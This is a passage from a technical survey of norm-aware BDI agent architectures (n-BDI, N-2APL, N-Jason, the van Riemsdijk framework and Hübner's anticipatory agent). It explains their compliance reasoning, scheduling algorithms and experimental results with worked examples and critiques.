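In the example, the firefighter has a 50% chance of surviving if it leaves and a 25% chance of saving another victim if it stays. It values both lives at 1. Leaving or staying also counts as a consequence, with a probability of 1 and a value of 0 because the firefighter is indifferent to the act itself. This adds 1 to the total weight but nothing to the total value. The weighted average is therefore 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 for leaving and 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20 for staying. The firefighter's willingness to comply is the difference, 0.13.

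This exceeds the example's threshold of 0.05, so the firefighter forms a desire to leave, with a strength of 0.32 × 0.13 = 0.04. (The article prints 0.01 instead of 0.13 in this product, but its result is correct.) The firefighter then abandons the rescue, although its intention to continue had the maximum strength of 1. The decision in this example therefore depends on the threshold, not on the strength of the desire.

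A norm can also fade gradually. When the firefighter agent starts to believe that the fire is out, it subtracts its confidence in that belief from the norm's relevance. If the relevance is 0.32, the obligation disappears once the agent is about one-third sure, even though the fire is probably still burning.

n-BDI does not replace the simulation in ν-BDI. The agent looks up the likely consequences of obeying or breaking one norm among its beliefs, and does not work through a plan step by step to find out which norms will come into force.

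### The fire-rescue study

Criado and colleagues tested n-BDI on simulated buildings, each a square grid 3 to 10 tiles wide. One fire started at a random position, and another broke out in every round. A single firefighter entered by the door and carried victims out. The firefighter died if fire cut off every path back to the door.

Criado and colleagues compared three firefighter designs. The first ignored the norm and kept going until it had rescued everyone it could reach. The second followed a fixed rule and left when the share of neighbouring tiles on fire exceeded 0.31. The third used n-BDI, with a compliance threshold of 0.08. They chose both thresholds by running 1,000 simulations for each candidate value and keeping the most successful value. They also varied how much the n-BDI firefighter valued its own life and the victims' lives. They then ran 1,000 simulations of each design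 for every combination of building size, door size and number of victims.

Success is the victims' survival rate multiplied by the firefighter's. The victims' rate is relative to the average number of victims that the firefighter without norms saves.

| Firefighter | Victims' survival | Firefighter's survival | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the norm | 99.96% | 22.49% | 22.48% |
| Fixed rule | 80.95% | 79.16% | 63.14% |
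| n-BDI, values both equally | 87.83% | 76.80% | 66.76% |
| n-BDI, values victims half as much | 84.22% | 79.80% | 66.17% |
| n-BDI, values itself half as much | 99.87% | 36.46% | 36.41% |

Most of the improvement came from having a rule for leaving at all. The fixed rule raised success by about 41 percentage points over ignoring the norm, and the best n-BDI firefighter added less than 4 points more. This second gain is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Criado and colleagues call it small and expect a larger one with several firefighters, but they did not test this.

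It is also unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning about the norm. The n-BDI firefighter used its distance from the door, its distance from nearby victims and whether it was already carrying someone, while the fixed rule used only the neighbouring fires. A fixed rule with the same information might have done as well.

The study tested uncertainty about the future more than uncertainty about the present. The firefighter could not know where the next fire would start, but it always saw correctly which neighbouring tiles were burning. Its degree of belief that the situation was risky equalled the share of neighbouring tiles on fire. The results therefore do not show how n-BDI would perform if smoke blocked the firefighter's view or its sensor was faulty.

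### Choosing the numbers

Meneguzzi and colleagues object that designers would find it hard to set so many numbers because their combined effect may be unpredictable. They are criticizing MaNEA, a related architecture by Criado and colleagues that also grades beliefs and the importance of norms, but the objection applies to n-BDI too. In the fire-rescue study, halving the value of the victims' lives lowered success by less than 1 point, while halving the value of the firefighter's own life lowered it by 30 points.

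Irrelevant facts can also change the result of the willingness formula. Suppose the firefighter learns that if it leaves, it will certainly leave behind a hose it does not care about. This adds a consequence with a probability of 1 and a value of 0. The average for obeying falls from 0.33 to 0.5 / 2.5 = 0.20, the same as for disobeying, so the firefighter's willingness to leave falls to zero and it stays in the burning building. Adding up the values, each multiplied by its probability, instead of averaging them would avoid this, because the hose would contribute nothing.

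ν-BDI needs fewer numbers, but it does not escape the objection. Winikoff and colleagues point out that it assumes the agent already knows the utilities, and the paper does not explain how a designer should obtain them. In the shelter example, the residents go to area 3 if the designer judges the medical equipment to be worth 1, and to unsafe area 2 if the designer judges it to be worth 3.

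## Scheduling plans under deadlines and sanctions

An agent may have several plans that each comply with its norms but not enough time for all of them. Scoring plan instances one at a time, as ν-BDI does, would not reveal this conflict, because it depends on how long the plans take together. *Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language whose agents choose a whole set of plans to commit to. When time is short, an agent drops the plans that matter least to it and accepts any resulting sanctions.

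### Obligations as goals with deadlines

N-2APL extends 2APL, an existing language for BDI agents, and leaves monitoring and sanctions to an outside organisation. An obligation has four parts:

⟨c, O(ι, o), d, s⟩

Under an obligation, agent ι must bring about state o before deadline d if condition c holds, or the organisation imposes sanction s. In the paper's example, a reviewer assigned a conference submission must return the review before the conference notifies authors of its decisions, or go on a blacklist. An agent is sanctioned once for missing an obligation but every time it violates a prohibition.

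The agent adopts each active obligation as a goal with a deadline, and keeps a separate list of prohibitions. Its only motive for obeying is to avoid sanctions, so the priority of a norm is the importance of avoiding its sanction. The programmer ranks these sanctions and the agent's own goals on a single scale. Alechina and colleagues call an agent social if it ranks every obligation above its own goals, and selfish if it does the reverse. A social agent meets all its obligations if it has plans for them that can be scheduled together. A selfish agent could incur every sanction in the system.

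### Which plans fit together

Each plan has an estimate of how long it takes. The programmer also marks some plans as atomic, meaning no two of them can run at the same time. Reviewing a paper might be atomic because it requires undivided attention, so the agent cannot review two papers at once. But it can review one while eating a sandwich on a train, because eating and travelling are not atomic.

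A set of plans is feasible if it meets three conditions:

- Every plan finishes by its deadline: ne(π) + et(π) − ex(π) ≤ dl(π). Here ne is the time when plan π next runs, et is its total duration, ex is the time already spent on it and dl is its deadline.
- No two atomic plans overlap.
- If an atomic plan is already running, it finishes before another one starts.

The last condition prevents the agent from pausing an atomic plan to run another. The agent can still abandon the running plan if something more important needs the time.

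### Building the schedule

The agent builds its schedule as follows:

1. It sorts its candidate plans by priority, with the most important first, and considers them in that order.
2. It compares the plan's effects with the prohibitions in force. If the plan would violate a prohibition that has a higher priority than the plan itself, the agent drops the plan.
3. If the plan is not atomic, the agent accepts it as long as it can finish by its deadline when started now.
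4. If the plan is atomic, the agent inserts it among the atomic plans it has already accepted, in order of deadline. It keeps the new plan only if all of them still finish on time.

In step 4, the agent needs to test the waiting plans in only one order, earliest deadline first, because that order meets every deadline if any order does. The time needed to build a schedule therefore grows at most with the square of the number of plans.

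For an invented example, suppose that a reviewing agent has three atomic plans at 09:00:

| Plan | Duration | Deadline | Priority | Result of missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with a family emergency | 3 hours | 13:00 | 3 (highest) | The agent's own goal fails |
| Review a paper for a major conference | 2 hours | 15:00 | 2 | The conference blacklists the agent |
| Review a paper for a workshop | 2 hours | 14:00 | 1 | The workshop blacklists the agent |

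The agent schedules the emergency from 09:00 to 12:00 and the conference review from 12:00 to 14:00. The workshop review has an earlier deadline than the conference review, so the agent tries to schedule it before the conference review, from 12:00 to 14:00. The workshop review would finish just in time, but the conference review would then end at 16:00, an hour after its deadline. The agent therefore drops the workshop review and accepts being blacklisted by the workshop.

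An agent that did the most urgent task first would have reviewed the workshop paper and missed the conference deadline. N-2APL uses priorities to decide which plans to accept and deadlines to order them.

The example also shows an error in the algorithm. When the agent tests the workshop review, the algorithm moves the start of the conference review from 12:00 to 14:00 but does not move it back after rejecting the workshop review. An agent that followed the code as printed would do nothing from 12:00 to 14:00, finish the conference review at 16:00 and incur both sanctions. An implementation should keep the new start times only if it accepts the new plan.

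Dybalova and colleagues produced the first implementation of N-2APL and used it for a game in which a truck carrying radioactive waste tries to avoid its pursuers. The truck's goals are to reach a certain position and to drop part of its load. The penalty for entering a forbidden area is 500 points. The programmer ranks reaching the position above avoiding this penalty, and avoiding the penalty above dropping the load. The truck will therefore cross the forbidden area if that is the only way to reach its position, but it won't enter the area to drop its load.

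### What the proof of rationality covers

Alechina and colleagues would ideally have the agent commit to an optimal set of plans, which is a feasible set with as many high-priority plans as possible or, if priorities are numbers, the highest total priority. But finding such a set is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. When all the plans have the same deadline, the task becomes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a limited space.

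They therefore prove something weaker, that the agent always commits to a preference-maximal set. Such a set is feasible, and at least one of the following is true of every plan left out of it:

- The plan could not meet its deadline even on its own.
- It does not fit together with some of the accepted plans, all of which are at least as important.
- It would violate a prohibition that is at least as important.

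A preference-maximal set can be far from optimal. In the paper's example, three atomic plans have equal priority, and the agent has time either for π₁ alone or for both π₂ and π₃. Only the pair is optimal, but π₁ alone is also preference-maximal, because π₂ and π₃ each conflict with π₁, which has the same priority. If the agent considers π₁ first, it achieves one goal instead of two.

The definition is also looser than the algorithm. It gives acceptable reasons for leaving a plan out, but requires only that the accepted plans fit together in time. A set could therefore count as preference-maximal even if one of its plans broke the most important prohibition. The agent avoids such sets only because step 2 of the algorithm rejects any plan that breaks that prohibition.

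The proof concerns the plans the agent considers, and it extends to the agent's goals only if no two planning rules apply to the same goal at once. For example, an agent might know two ways to review a paper, a thorough one that takes three hours and a quick one that takes an hour. It might commit to the thorough plan and then have no time for a second review, although the quick plan would have left time for both reviews.

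The test for prohibitions can also restrict the agent more than the norms require. N-2APL plans can contain alternative branches, such as taking the bridge if it is open and otherwise crossing a private field. The agent counts the effects of every action in the plan, including those in branches it may never take. If a norm forbids crossing the field, the agent treats the whole plan as a violation even when the bridge is open.

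### The price of fast scheduling

N-2APL's prohibitions have no deadlines. This restriction keeps scheduling tractable, meaning that the time it takes grows at most polynomially with the number of plans. If a prohibition ended at a known time, a plan could be forbidden before that time and allowed afterwards. The agent would then have to schedule plans with earliest start times as well as deadlines, which is NP-complete and hard to approximate.

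The drawback is that the agent cannot plan around the end of a prohibition. Suppose a ban on entering the classified room lasts until a meeting ends at 15:00. At 14:00, a cleaning robot written in N-2APL would reject a plan to clean the room at 16:00 unless cleaning the room outranked the ban, even though the plan would break no norm.

Alechina and colleagues defend other restrictions in the same way, proving that without each one, the agent either loses its guarantee of rationality or needs an intractable procedure. An atomic plan cannot be part of a longer non-atomic plan, because the agent would have to work out when the atomic part could start. The agent must also be able to carry out actions from different plans in parallel. If the actions had to take turns, each plan's duration would depend on what else the agent was doing.

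These theorems describe how scheduling gets harder as the number of plans grows, but many agents have only a few plans to schedule. Ten candidate plans form 1,024 possible sets, which a computer could check almost instantly. An agent with so few plans could therefore search for the optimal set, but the search would take too long for an agent with hundreds.

### One important goal against many lesser ones

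N-2APL assumes that achieving one goal is always better than achieving any number of lower-priority goals, and the same applies to avoiding sanctions. This assumption makes scheduling tractable, and it means the programmer doesn't have to put a number on each sanction. Alechina and colleagues point out that a reviewer may know that being late for a major conference is worse than being late for a workshop, without knowing whether it is as bad as being late for two workshops.

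The assumption can lead to poor decisions. Suppose the agent has four hours to write either one review for the major conference or one review for each of four workshops. It will write the conference review and accept four sanctions. It would do the same if there were forty workshops and each review took six minutes. An agent that ranked its options by adding up their utilities could decide that the workshops' sanctions together outweighed the conference's.

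The agent also ignores how many prohibitions a plan violates and how often. It compares the plan only with the most important prohibition the plan would break. If the plan is more important than that prohibition, the agent will accept the plan, even if it also breaks ten less important ones or breaks the same one repeatedly and incurs a sanction each time.

If every goal and sanction has a different priority, the scheduler's choice no longer depends on how the agent happens to order plans of equal priority. Vikhorev, Alechina and Logan (2011) note in *Agent programming with priorities and deadlines* that in AgentSpeak(RT), an earlier language for agents with deadlines, the scheduler can choose only one set of plans when all priorities differ. But the programmer then has to decide which of two equally serious sanctions comes first, and that sanction will outweigh any number of sanctions below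 it.

### When estimates of duration are wrong

N-2APL also assumes that each plan takes a fixed time that the agent knows in advance. Alechina and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, although the agent needs some estimate to tell whether its plans fit together. Dybalova's later work on the language, *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives* (2017), keeps the assumption.

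A fixed estimate can be crude. The truck's plan for moving to position (X, Y) has an estimated duration of one minute for all values of X and Y, so a trip to the next square on the map gets the same estimate as a trip right across it. The agent may drop an obligation that it had time to meet if the estimate is too long, or give up a less important plan to make room for one that it then fails to finish if the estimate is too short.

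Estimating the duration of each plan instance separately would be more accurate. *Intention Selection with Deadlines*, by Yao, Logan and Thangarajah, lets an action's estimated duration depend on the agent's beliefs about, for example, how far it has to travel or whether a hallway is busy at that time of day.

AgentSpeak(RT) handles this uncertainty by recording, for each plan, the probability that it will finish within a given time. The programmer sets the confidence level the agent requires. Suppose a review takes up to two hours in half of all cases and up to three hours in nine cases out of ten. An agent that requires 90% confidence will set aside three hours. It will usually finish early, but reserving the extra hour may already have led it to turn down another review.

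A plan can fail because of later events even when the estimate was accurate. In an example from Vikhorev and colleagues, a trading agent has spent 30 of the 50 time units it needs to prepare its own bid when a client asks it to bid in another auction. The agent doesn't have time for both, and the client's request has a higher priority, so it abandons its own bid and loses the work it has done.

The chance that an agent will complete a plan is estimated by multiplying the chance that the plan fits into the schedule, the chance that nothing more important displaces it and the required level of confidence. If each were 90%, the estimate would be about 73%.

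Deadlines in both languages are also absolute. Once an agent can no longer meet an obligation in time, the agent stops trying because the sanction is certain. In the reviewing example, the agent is free from 14:00 and could finish the workshop review by 16:00, two hours late. The workshop's organisers might well prefer a late review to none, but the agent has no reason to write one. Yao and colleagues give each goal a preferred time as well as a final deadline, so that a late result still has some value. A society of N-2APL agents could do something similar by adding an obligation to submit late reviews by a second deadline, with its own sanction.

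### Norms that the programmer did not foresee

An N-2APL agent needs a plan to achieve the state that an obligation requires. In many BDI systems, the programmer instead writes plans that respond to particular norms and ranks them above all the agent's other plans. In *N-Jason*, Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) object that such an agent ignores any norm its programmer did not foresee, and so may incur a sanction. It also cannot choose whether to obey the norms it does recognise.

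N-Jason extends Jason, a widely used version of AgentSpeak(L), with a scheduler based on the one in AgentSpeak(RT). Like N-2APL, it lets an agent weigh norms against its own goals. It adds a way to match an unfamiliar norm with a plan that the programmer wrote for another purpose.

In the paper's example, a robot serves beer in a pub when a fire alarm goes off. An outside institution sends it the obligation obl(at(0, 0), 115, 100), which requires it to be at the exit, position (0, 0), by time 115, with a priority of 100. The robot's program does not mention fires or evacuations. The robot deals with the norm as follows:

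1. It looks for a plan that responds to this obligation and finds none.
2. It extracts the required event, at(0, 0), and turns it into a goal with the same deadline and priority.
3. It searches its library for a plan that could achieve this goal and finds its general plan for moving to any position (X, Y). If it had found nothing, it would have ignored the norm.
4. It checks the plan's context condition and creates an instance with X = 0 and Y = 0.
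5. It passes the instance to the scheduler, which compares it with the robot's other intentions.

The robot handles an unfamiliar prohibition more simply, by adding the forbidden event to a list. It schedules a plan that matches any prohibitions only if the plan has a higher priority than all of them. N-2APL's algorithm is slightly more permissive because it also accepts a plan whose priority equals the prohibition's.

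The pub example does not quite follow the published algorithm. At time 100, the robot has three orders that each take 10 time units, with deadlines of 115, 130 and 130. The paper describes the order due at 115 as infeasible and drops it, but a correct scheduler would keep all three, because the robot could deliver that order by 110 and the others by 120 and 130.

The obligation to evacuate also doesn't keep the robot out of the burning pub, as the institution presumably intended. Going to the exit takes only 5 time units, so the robot still has time to deliver a remaining beer before its deadline. Nothing cancels that order, so the robot would go to the exit and then return to serve the customer. To prevent this, the institution would also have to prohibit the robot from going back in, with a higher priority than the order.

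N-Jason keeps an obligation separate from the agent's own goal even when both call for the same plan, because they may have different deadlines and priorities. If the robot already has the goal of going to a position and then receives an obligation to go there, it forms two intentions. The scheduler sets aside time for each, even though one trip could satisfy both, so it may drop a third plan for lack of time.

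The agent's freedom to weigh a norm also depends on who sets the priorities. In N-2APL, the agent's programmer ranks the sanctions, whereas in N-Jason each obligation comes with a priority already set. An institution that gave all its norms a priority of 1,000 could therefore make them override everything an N-Jason agent wanted to do.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The method works only if the norm and the plan use the same terms, so a robot with a plan for at(X, Y) would ignore an obligation to leave(pub). How an agent decides whether to comply is built into the language, and a programmer can adjust it only through deadlines, durations and priorities. An agent may also surprise its programmer by using a plan in a situation it wasn't written for. However, the method lets older agents respond to new norms without anyone rewriting their plans.

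### How well the schedulers perform

The papers that introduced N-2APL and N-Jason use examples to show how the languages work, but do not measure how many obligations their agents meet. Lee and colleagues write that N-Jason still needs a proper evaluation. Lee later used N-Jason in *Norm Awareness for Virtual Characters Behaviour* to control virtual characters as they walked past one another, took part in guided tours and evacuated a building. The tests measured how many collisions the characters avoided and how quickly they responded to urgent norms. Dybalova tested a broader framework built around N-2APL with mixed teams of people and software agents playing a computer game. The experiments supported the use of norms to coordinate such teams, but do not show whether the scheduler chooses good sets of plans.

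The clearest figures are for AgentSpeak(RT), from a test without norms. Yao and colleagues compared AgentSpeak(RT) with their own scheduler, SR, which simulates many ways of interleaving the steps of different plans and chooses the next step that leads to the most goals achieved. They gave agents 50 sets of ten goals. Each goal involved collecting two blocks and stacking them at a given place, which took 3,300 time units on average. Three goals were available at the start, and a new one arrived every 1,650 units.

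| Deadline for each goal (time units) | Goals achieved by AgentSpeak(RT), out of 10 | Goals achieved by SR, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 15,000 | 6.96 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 5.38 | 10 |
| 7,500 | 5.04 | 9.34 |

AgentSpeak(RT) avoids conflicts by carrying out plans one at a time if they might interfere with each other. Two new goals arrive in the time it takes to complete one, so, as one would expect, the agent achieves only about half of them when deadlines are tight. SR, by contrast, can work on several towers at once. The task suits this approach particularly well because the agent can carry any number of blocks, so it can collect blocks for several towers on the same trip.

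N-Jason also schedules its intentions one after another, and N-2APL does the same with atomic plans. If the goals in this test had been obligations, an agent that worked through them in sequence would have incurred almost five sanctions per set at the tightest deadline, most of which it had time to avoid.

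## Preventing violations that arise later in execution

Simulating a plan instance, as ν-BDI does, reveals only the changes that the plan itself causes. The agent can still break a norm before the plan ends if other agents or its other plans change the world, or if its society introduces a new norm.

An agent can guard against violations that arise later in execution by checking each action just before taking it. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) formalises this approach. Hübner and colleagues presented an agent at the COINE workshop in 2026 that instead simulates everything it would do to reach a goal before committing to that goal.

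### Norms as rules about the next step

The 2015 framework is for agents that move between organisations with different norms. *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a rescue robot. One team may require the robot to report each room it has surveyed before it goes to another, while the next team may have no such rule. Both papers assume that the agent has already decided to obey the norms and cover only how it can do so.

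They write norms in linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of states with terms such as "always", "next" and "before". A standard method translates these formulas into simpler rules, and the framework uses two forms:

- **Present-time rule,** φ ⇒ ψ: whenever φ holds in a state, ψ must hold in the same state.
- **Step rule,** φ ⇒ ○ψ: whenever φ holds in a state, ψ must hold in the next one.

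The agent can check either form by looking at one action and its result. Suppose a robot that enters a room must send its team a message before it leaves. The translation adds a marker, w, which means that the robot is still waiting to send the message:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| entered ⇒ ¬leave | The robot cannot enter and leave in the same step |
| entered ⇒ (w ∨ send) | On entering, the robot either sends the message or starts waiting |
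| w ⇒ ○¬leave | While it is waiting, its next action cannot be to leave |
| w ⇒ ○(w ∨ send) | After its next action, it has sent the message or is still waiting |

In the 2013 version, the norm applies whenever the robot is in a room it has surveyed, which is still true after it reports. If the norm is taken literally, a robot that reports and then does something else before leaving has to report again.

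The framework does not include rules requiring that something eventually happen, so a robot that never leaves the room never has to send the message. Its norms can require or forbid actions but not states, so a designer would have to express a ban on being in the classified room as a ban on entering it.

### How the agent adapts to a new norm

The framework treats the agent's program as given. It needs to know which actions are possible in each state and which of them the program would choose. The norms are in a separate set, so a new one can affect the agent's very next action without anyone changing the program. At each step, the agent does the following:

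1. It looks for an action that its program would choose and that satisfies every norm.
2. If there is none, it takes any other possible action that satisfies every norm. It can also wait, which changes nothing in the world but lets markers such as w change.
3. If even waiting would violate a norm, it stops.

Because the program's choices come first, the agent departs from them only when the norms require it. With no norms, it behaves exactly as programmed until the program has nothing left to do. Step 2 would then let it take any possible action, although van Riemsdijk and colleagues mention that a designer could limit it to waiting.

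Step 2 also lets the robot send a message that its program never mentions. Under the 2013 rule, the agent could add only actions that some norm might require. This left it with no lawful move if norms forbade all its program's choices and required nothing else. The 2015 rule solves this by allowing any lawful action, but the agent has no reason to prefer a useful one. For example, a robot that may not leave yet could either wait or start moving rubble.

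Because of the order of the steps, the agent puts off its obligations for as long as its own program offers an action the norms allow. In 2013, van Riemsdijk and colleagues called this a lazy strategy and compared it with a greedy one, in which the agent does what the norms require as early as possible. They point out that either can fail. A lazy agent may delay until two required actions fall due at once, or until it can no longer perform a required action. A greedy agent may obey early and end up in a state where the norms block what it wanted to do next.

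### Weak and strong compliance

An agent complies weakly with its norms if every action it takes satisfies them, even if it sometimes has to stop. It complies strongly if it also never has to stop. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot in a care home. The patient's family requires the robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and the physician requires it to hold a device as soon as asked. If the family enters just as the physician asks, the robot cannot do both, so it stops. This counts as weak compliance, but the family and the physician would each say that the robot had broken their rule.

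Weak compliance is easy to guarantee because every agent in the framework stops when it has no lawful action. Every agent therefore complies weakly with every set of norms, even contradictory ones. The 2013 paper acknowledges that an agent that never did anything would also comply weakly.

An action that is lawful now can also make a later obligation impossible. In this invented run, a rescue robot's radio works only while the door of the room is open. The norm is:

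surveyed ∧ ¬reported ⇒ ○report

The robot's program shuts the door to keep out smoke and then surveys the room.

| Step | State | Required next action | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Door open, room not surveyed | None | Shuts the door |
| 2 | Door shut, room not surveyed | None | Surveys the room |
| 3 | Door shut, room surveyed but not reported | Report | Stops |

At step 3 the robot cannot report because the door is shut. The norm requires its next action to be a report, so it cannot open the door or wait without violating the norm. The robot is therefore permanently stuck, even though opening the door would allow it to report. Its run is weakly compliant because shutting the door and surveying the room were both lawful.

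The robot's last chance to avoid the violation was at step 2, when it could have reopened the door before surveying. It missed this chance because it checks only its next action. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues chose this kind of check because looking further ahead takes more computation, and they accept that the agent will sometimes run into conflicts as a result.

### What the proofs guarantee

A state is in conflict if the norms leave the agent no way to continue. The agent may be unable to perform a required action, as in the room with the shut door. Another norm may forbid the action, or the norms may require two actions at once, as in the care home. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent complies strongly if and only if none of its possible runs contains a state in conflict.

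An agent fails this test if even one run violates a norm, so a robot that sometimes surveys with the door open and sometimes with it shut does not comply strongly, even though half its choices are harmless. The theorem also doesn't help the robot choose, because a designer would have to examine every state the robot could reach under its norms, which the framework does not do while the agent is running.

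Another theorem, which concerns only the norms, gives a logical formula that can be true exactly when some agent could comply strongly with them. A designer can use it to check whether a set of norms is contradictory. Passing this check does not guarantee that the designer's own robot could comply, because the agent that could may have different abilities or start in a different state.

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues also identify three types of norms that are safe, meaning that strong compliance is guaranteed:

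- **Norms that only forbid actions in the next step.** The agent can always wait, since the language has no way to forbid waiting.
- **Norms that only require actions in the next step,** if the agent can perform the action whenever the norm applies and no two norms apply at once.
- **Norms that require one action to come before another.** The agent can always postpone the later action.

These guarantees hold only for sets of norms that are all of the same type. If one norm requires the robot to hold a device and another forbids holding it, each norm is safe alone but the two together are not. The guarantee for ordering norms can also be of little use, because a robot that must report before leaving and leave before reporting complies with both norms by waiting forever.

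The norm about reporting fails the condition for required actions, because the robot cannot report whenever a room is surveyed and unreported. A designer could repair it by adding that the door must be open:

surveyed ∧ ¬reported ∧ open ⇒ ○report

The robot can now survey the room behind a shut door, and it has to report as soon as it opens the door to leave. The report comes later than the original norm required, but the robot no longer gets stuck.

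All these results assume that only the agent's own actions change the world, so nothing changes while the agent waits. The care-home example doesn't fit this assumption well, since the family and the physician act independently. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues leave the effects of other agents to later work.

### Simulating a goal before committing to it

Hübner and colleagues begin with an agent that travels across a grid and discovers that some squares belong to a restricted traffic zone. If the agent checks only its next move, it may travel a long way before finding that it cannot lawfully continue. Comparing the norm with the agent's goal would not help either, because a ban on being at (10, 20) does not conflict with the goal of reaching (40, 50), even though the agent's route may pass through (10, 20).

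Their agent uses three models to foresee the problem:

- **The environment:** the state that follows from each action in each state.
- **The agent itself:** the actions its plans offer in each state, in order of preference.
- **The norms:** how the norms in force change as the environment changes, and whether any is violated.

The agent needs the model of norms because a position in the zone is unlawful only while the ban is active. When it has a new goal, it proceeds as follows:

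1. It simulates taking its preferred action in every state until it reaches the goal or violates a norm.
2. If it reaches the goal lawfully, it commits to the goal.
3. If it foresees a violation, it searches the other options that its plans offer, both in the current state and in later ones.
4. Among the lawful sequences it finds, it picks the one closest to its preferences. It numbers the options in each state by preference and adds up the numbers, so taking the second option once and the first option twice scores 4, and a lower total is better.
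5. If it finds no lawful sequence, it drops the goal.

In the implementation, the agent copies itself and the system of norms and runs the copies in a simulated environment. The copied agent decides the same way as the original, except that it cannot simulate the future.

The printed definition ends a simulation only when the agent reaches its goal or violates a norm. If the agent's preferences led it into a loop, the simulation would never end, so an implementation needs another stopping rule, such as a time limit.

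### Crossing the traffic zone

In the example, the norm forbids the agent from being in the zone after step 10 and before step 1,000. The agent's preferred route, which is also the shortest, crosses the zone and would violate the norm. The agent finds a route that uses part of the zone until step 10 and then stays outside it. This route is shorter than one that avoids the zone altogether.

When Hübner and colleagues changed the norm so that the ban applied only before step 10, the same agent stood still for six steps and then took its preferred route. They had not changed its plans, which do not mention norms. An agent that treated the zone as blocked would have taken the long way round in both cases, although neither norm required it to.

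The method also works for obligations. In another example, if a portal is less than 5 units from an agent's destination, the agent must visit it before arriving. Arriving without having visited the portal counts as a violation, which the simulation can detect like any other.

The traffic example shows that the agent can use a norm's start and end times. It doesn't show how much this saves, because the paper gives no route lengths or running times, and the grid has only one agent.

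### The cost of looking ahead

To detect a violation, the agent simulates only its preferred action in each state, so computation grows linearly with the length of the route. Searching for an alternative takes much more computation, because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the depth of the search.

Hübner, Burattini and colleagues (2025), in *Reflexive anticipatory reasoning by BDI agents*, measured these costs with an earlier version of the simulator. Their tests had no norms. The agent had to avoid getting stuck behind walls, which it recognised by returning to a position it had already visited. On the simplest map, it needed 10 simulated states to foresee that it would get stuck, but thousands to find a way round. The number depended on whether it preferred to change course early or late:

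| Map | States visited, early change | Actions on route, early change | States visited, late change | Actions on route, late change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 8,414 | 15 | 2,578 | 19 |
| U | 3,489 | 23 | 6,890 | 26 |
| H | 12,353 | 25 | 11,053 | 28 |

Changing course early gave the shorter route on every map, but neither strategy was always cheaper to compute.

A programmer can reduce the computation by giving the agent fewer options. On map H, removing the three northward moves cut the number of states visited by about 35%. A*, a standard search algorithm, visited a similar number of states to the paper's method. It is a fairer comparison than the paper's figure of 8²⁵ states for a basic search, which applies only if the search doesn't keep track of the squares it has already reached.

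Hübner and colleagues then let walls appear and disappear at random, so the agent needs a rule for how far ahead to look. At each simulated step, it assumes the most likely outcome and multiplies that outcome's probability by those of the earlier steps. It stops when the product falls below a required level of certainty. If every step were 98% certain, an agent that required 90% certainty would look 5 steps ahead, and one that required 30% would look 59.

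| Share of steps at which a wall changes | Best required certainty overall |
|---|---|
| About 0.1 | About 0.3 |
| About 0.5 | About 0.7 |
| About 0.8 | About 0.9 |

The agent should therefore look far ahead when the world changes slowly and only a little way when it changes quickly. The wrong setting can keep it from reaching its goal. With a required certainty of 0.9 and walls changing at about a tenth of the steps, the agent crossed the grid in only 30% of the runs. A run counted as a failure once the agent had visited more than 13,000 states, so the failures came from searching too long. An agent that picked a random option whenever it foresaw trouble always got across, though by a much longer route. In a fast-changing grid, the random agent's routes were about as short as the searching agent's.

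These settings come from one type of grid and concern an agent that wants to avoid delay. A random move that only wastes time in a maze could break a norm in a traffic zone.

### The plan library as a safety boundary

The 2026 agent never writes a new plan, even when it has no lawful way to reach its goal. Hübner and colleagues treat the plan library as the boundary of safe behaviour. They assume that an expert has written and checked the plans before the agent runs, whereas a plan the agent invented could have unwanted effects. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), by contrast, lists the ability to generate plans while a BDI agent is running among the benefits of large language models, because the agent then need not rely on its library alone.

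The protection the boundary gives depends on the size of the plans. The library for the grid contains ten plans: one for having arrived, eight for moving one square in each direction and one for standing still. The agent can combine these into any route between free squares, so the library prevents it from moving into an obstacle but doesn't rule out unwise routes. If the library instead contained whole routes that an expert had checked, the boundary would give more protection, but the agent would have fewer alternatives when a norm blocked one.

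In the 2025 program, the agent adds the sequence it has found to its library as the preferred plan for that goal. Every step comes from an existing plan, but nobody has checked the sequence as a whole. A designer who relies on the boundary would therefore have to ensure that the plans are safe in every combination the agent could choose.

The 2015 framework allows a wider range of actions. When the norms rule out every action the agent would take under its original program, the agent may take any action that it can perform and that no norm forbids. To keep such an agent safe, a designer would need a norm against every dangerous action, including those the agent would never have taken under its original program.

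### When the agent's model is wrong

The 2015 agent has to know what its actions would do in the current state, but it doesn't need to predict anything beyond that. If it wrongly believes that its radio works, it may try to report and fail, which breaks the norm. If it notices what happened, it makes its next decision from the state it is actually in. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues include a monitor for unexpected violations and a process for responding to them in their architecture, but they don't develop either one.

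The 2026 agent has to predict every step to its goal correctly, and small errors accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of going as predicted, a 25-step route has only about a 60% chance. The agent may commit a violation it failed to foresee. It may also foresee one that would never have happened, and take a detour or give up a lawful goal. Because it never breaks a norm on purpose, a false alarm about a trivial norm can make it give up the goal just as easily as one about a serious norm. Hübner and colleagues plan to let later versions weigh a violation against the goal.

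In the room with the shut door, the 2026 agent would foresee its violation before it touched the door. It would survey with the door open if its plans allowed that, and otherwise drop the goal. In the care home it would foresee nothing, because its model assumes that nobody else changes the environment. The 2015 robot would notice both demands when they arrived, but could respond only by stopping.

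The 2026 agent simulates the future only when it takes on a goal, because simulating continuously would take a lot of computation. It could therefore miss a norm introduced halfway through the route until it takes on its next goal. The 2025 version for changing environments repeats the simulation before every action, which would detect the new norm. But Hübner and colleagues point out that if a search takes ten minutes, the agent perceives and reacts to nothing during that time. They suggest running the search in parallel with the agent's other reasoning.

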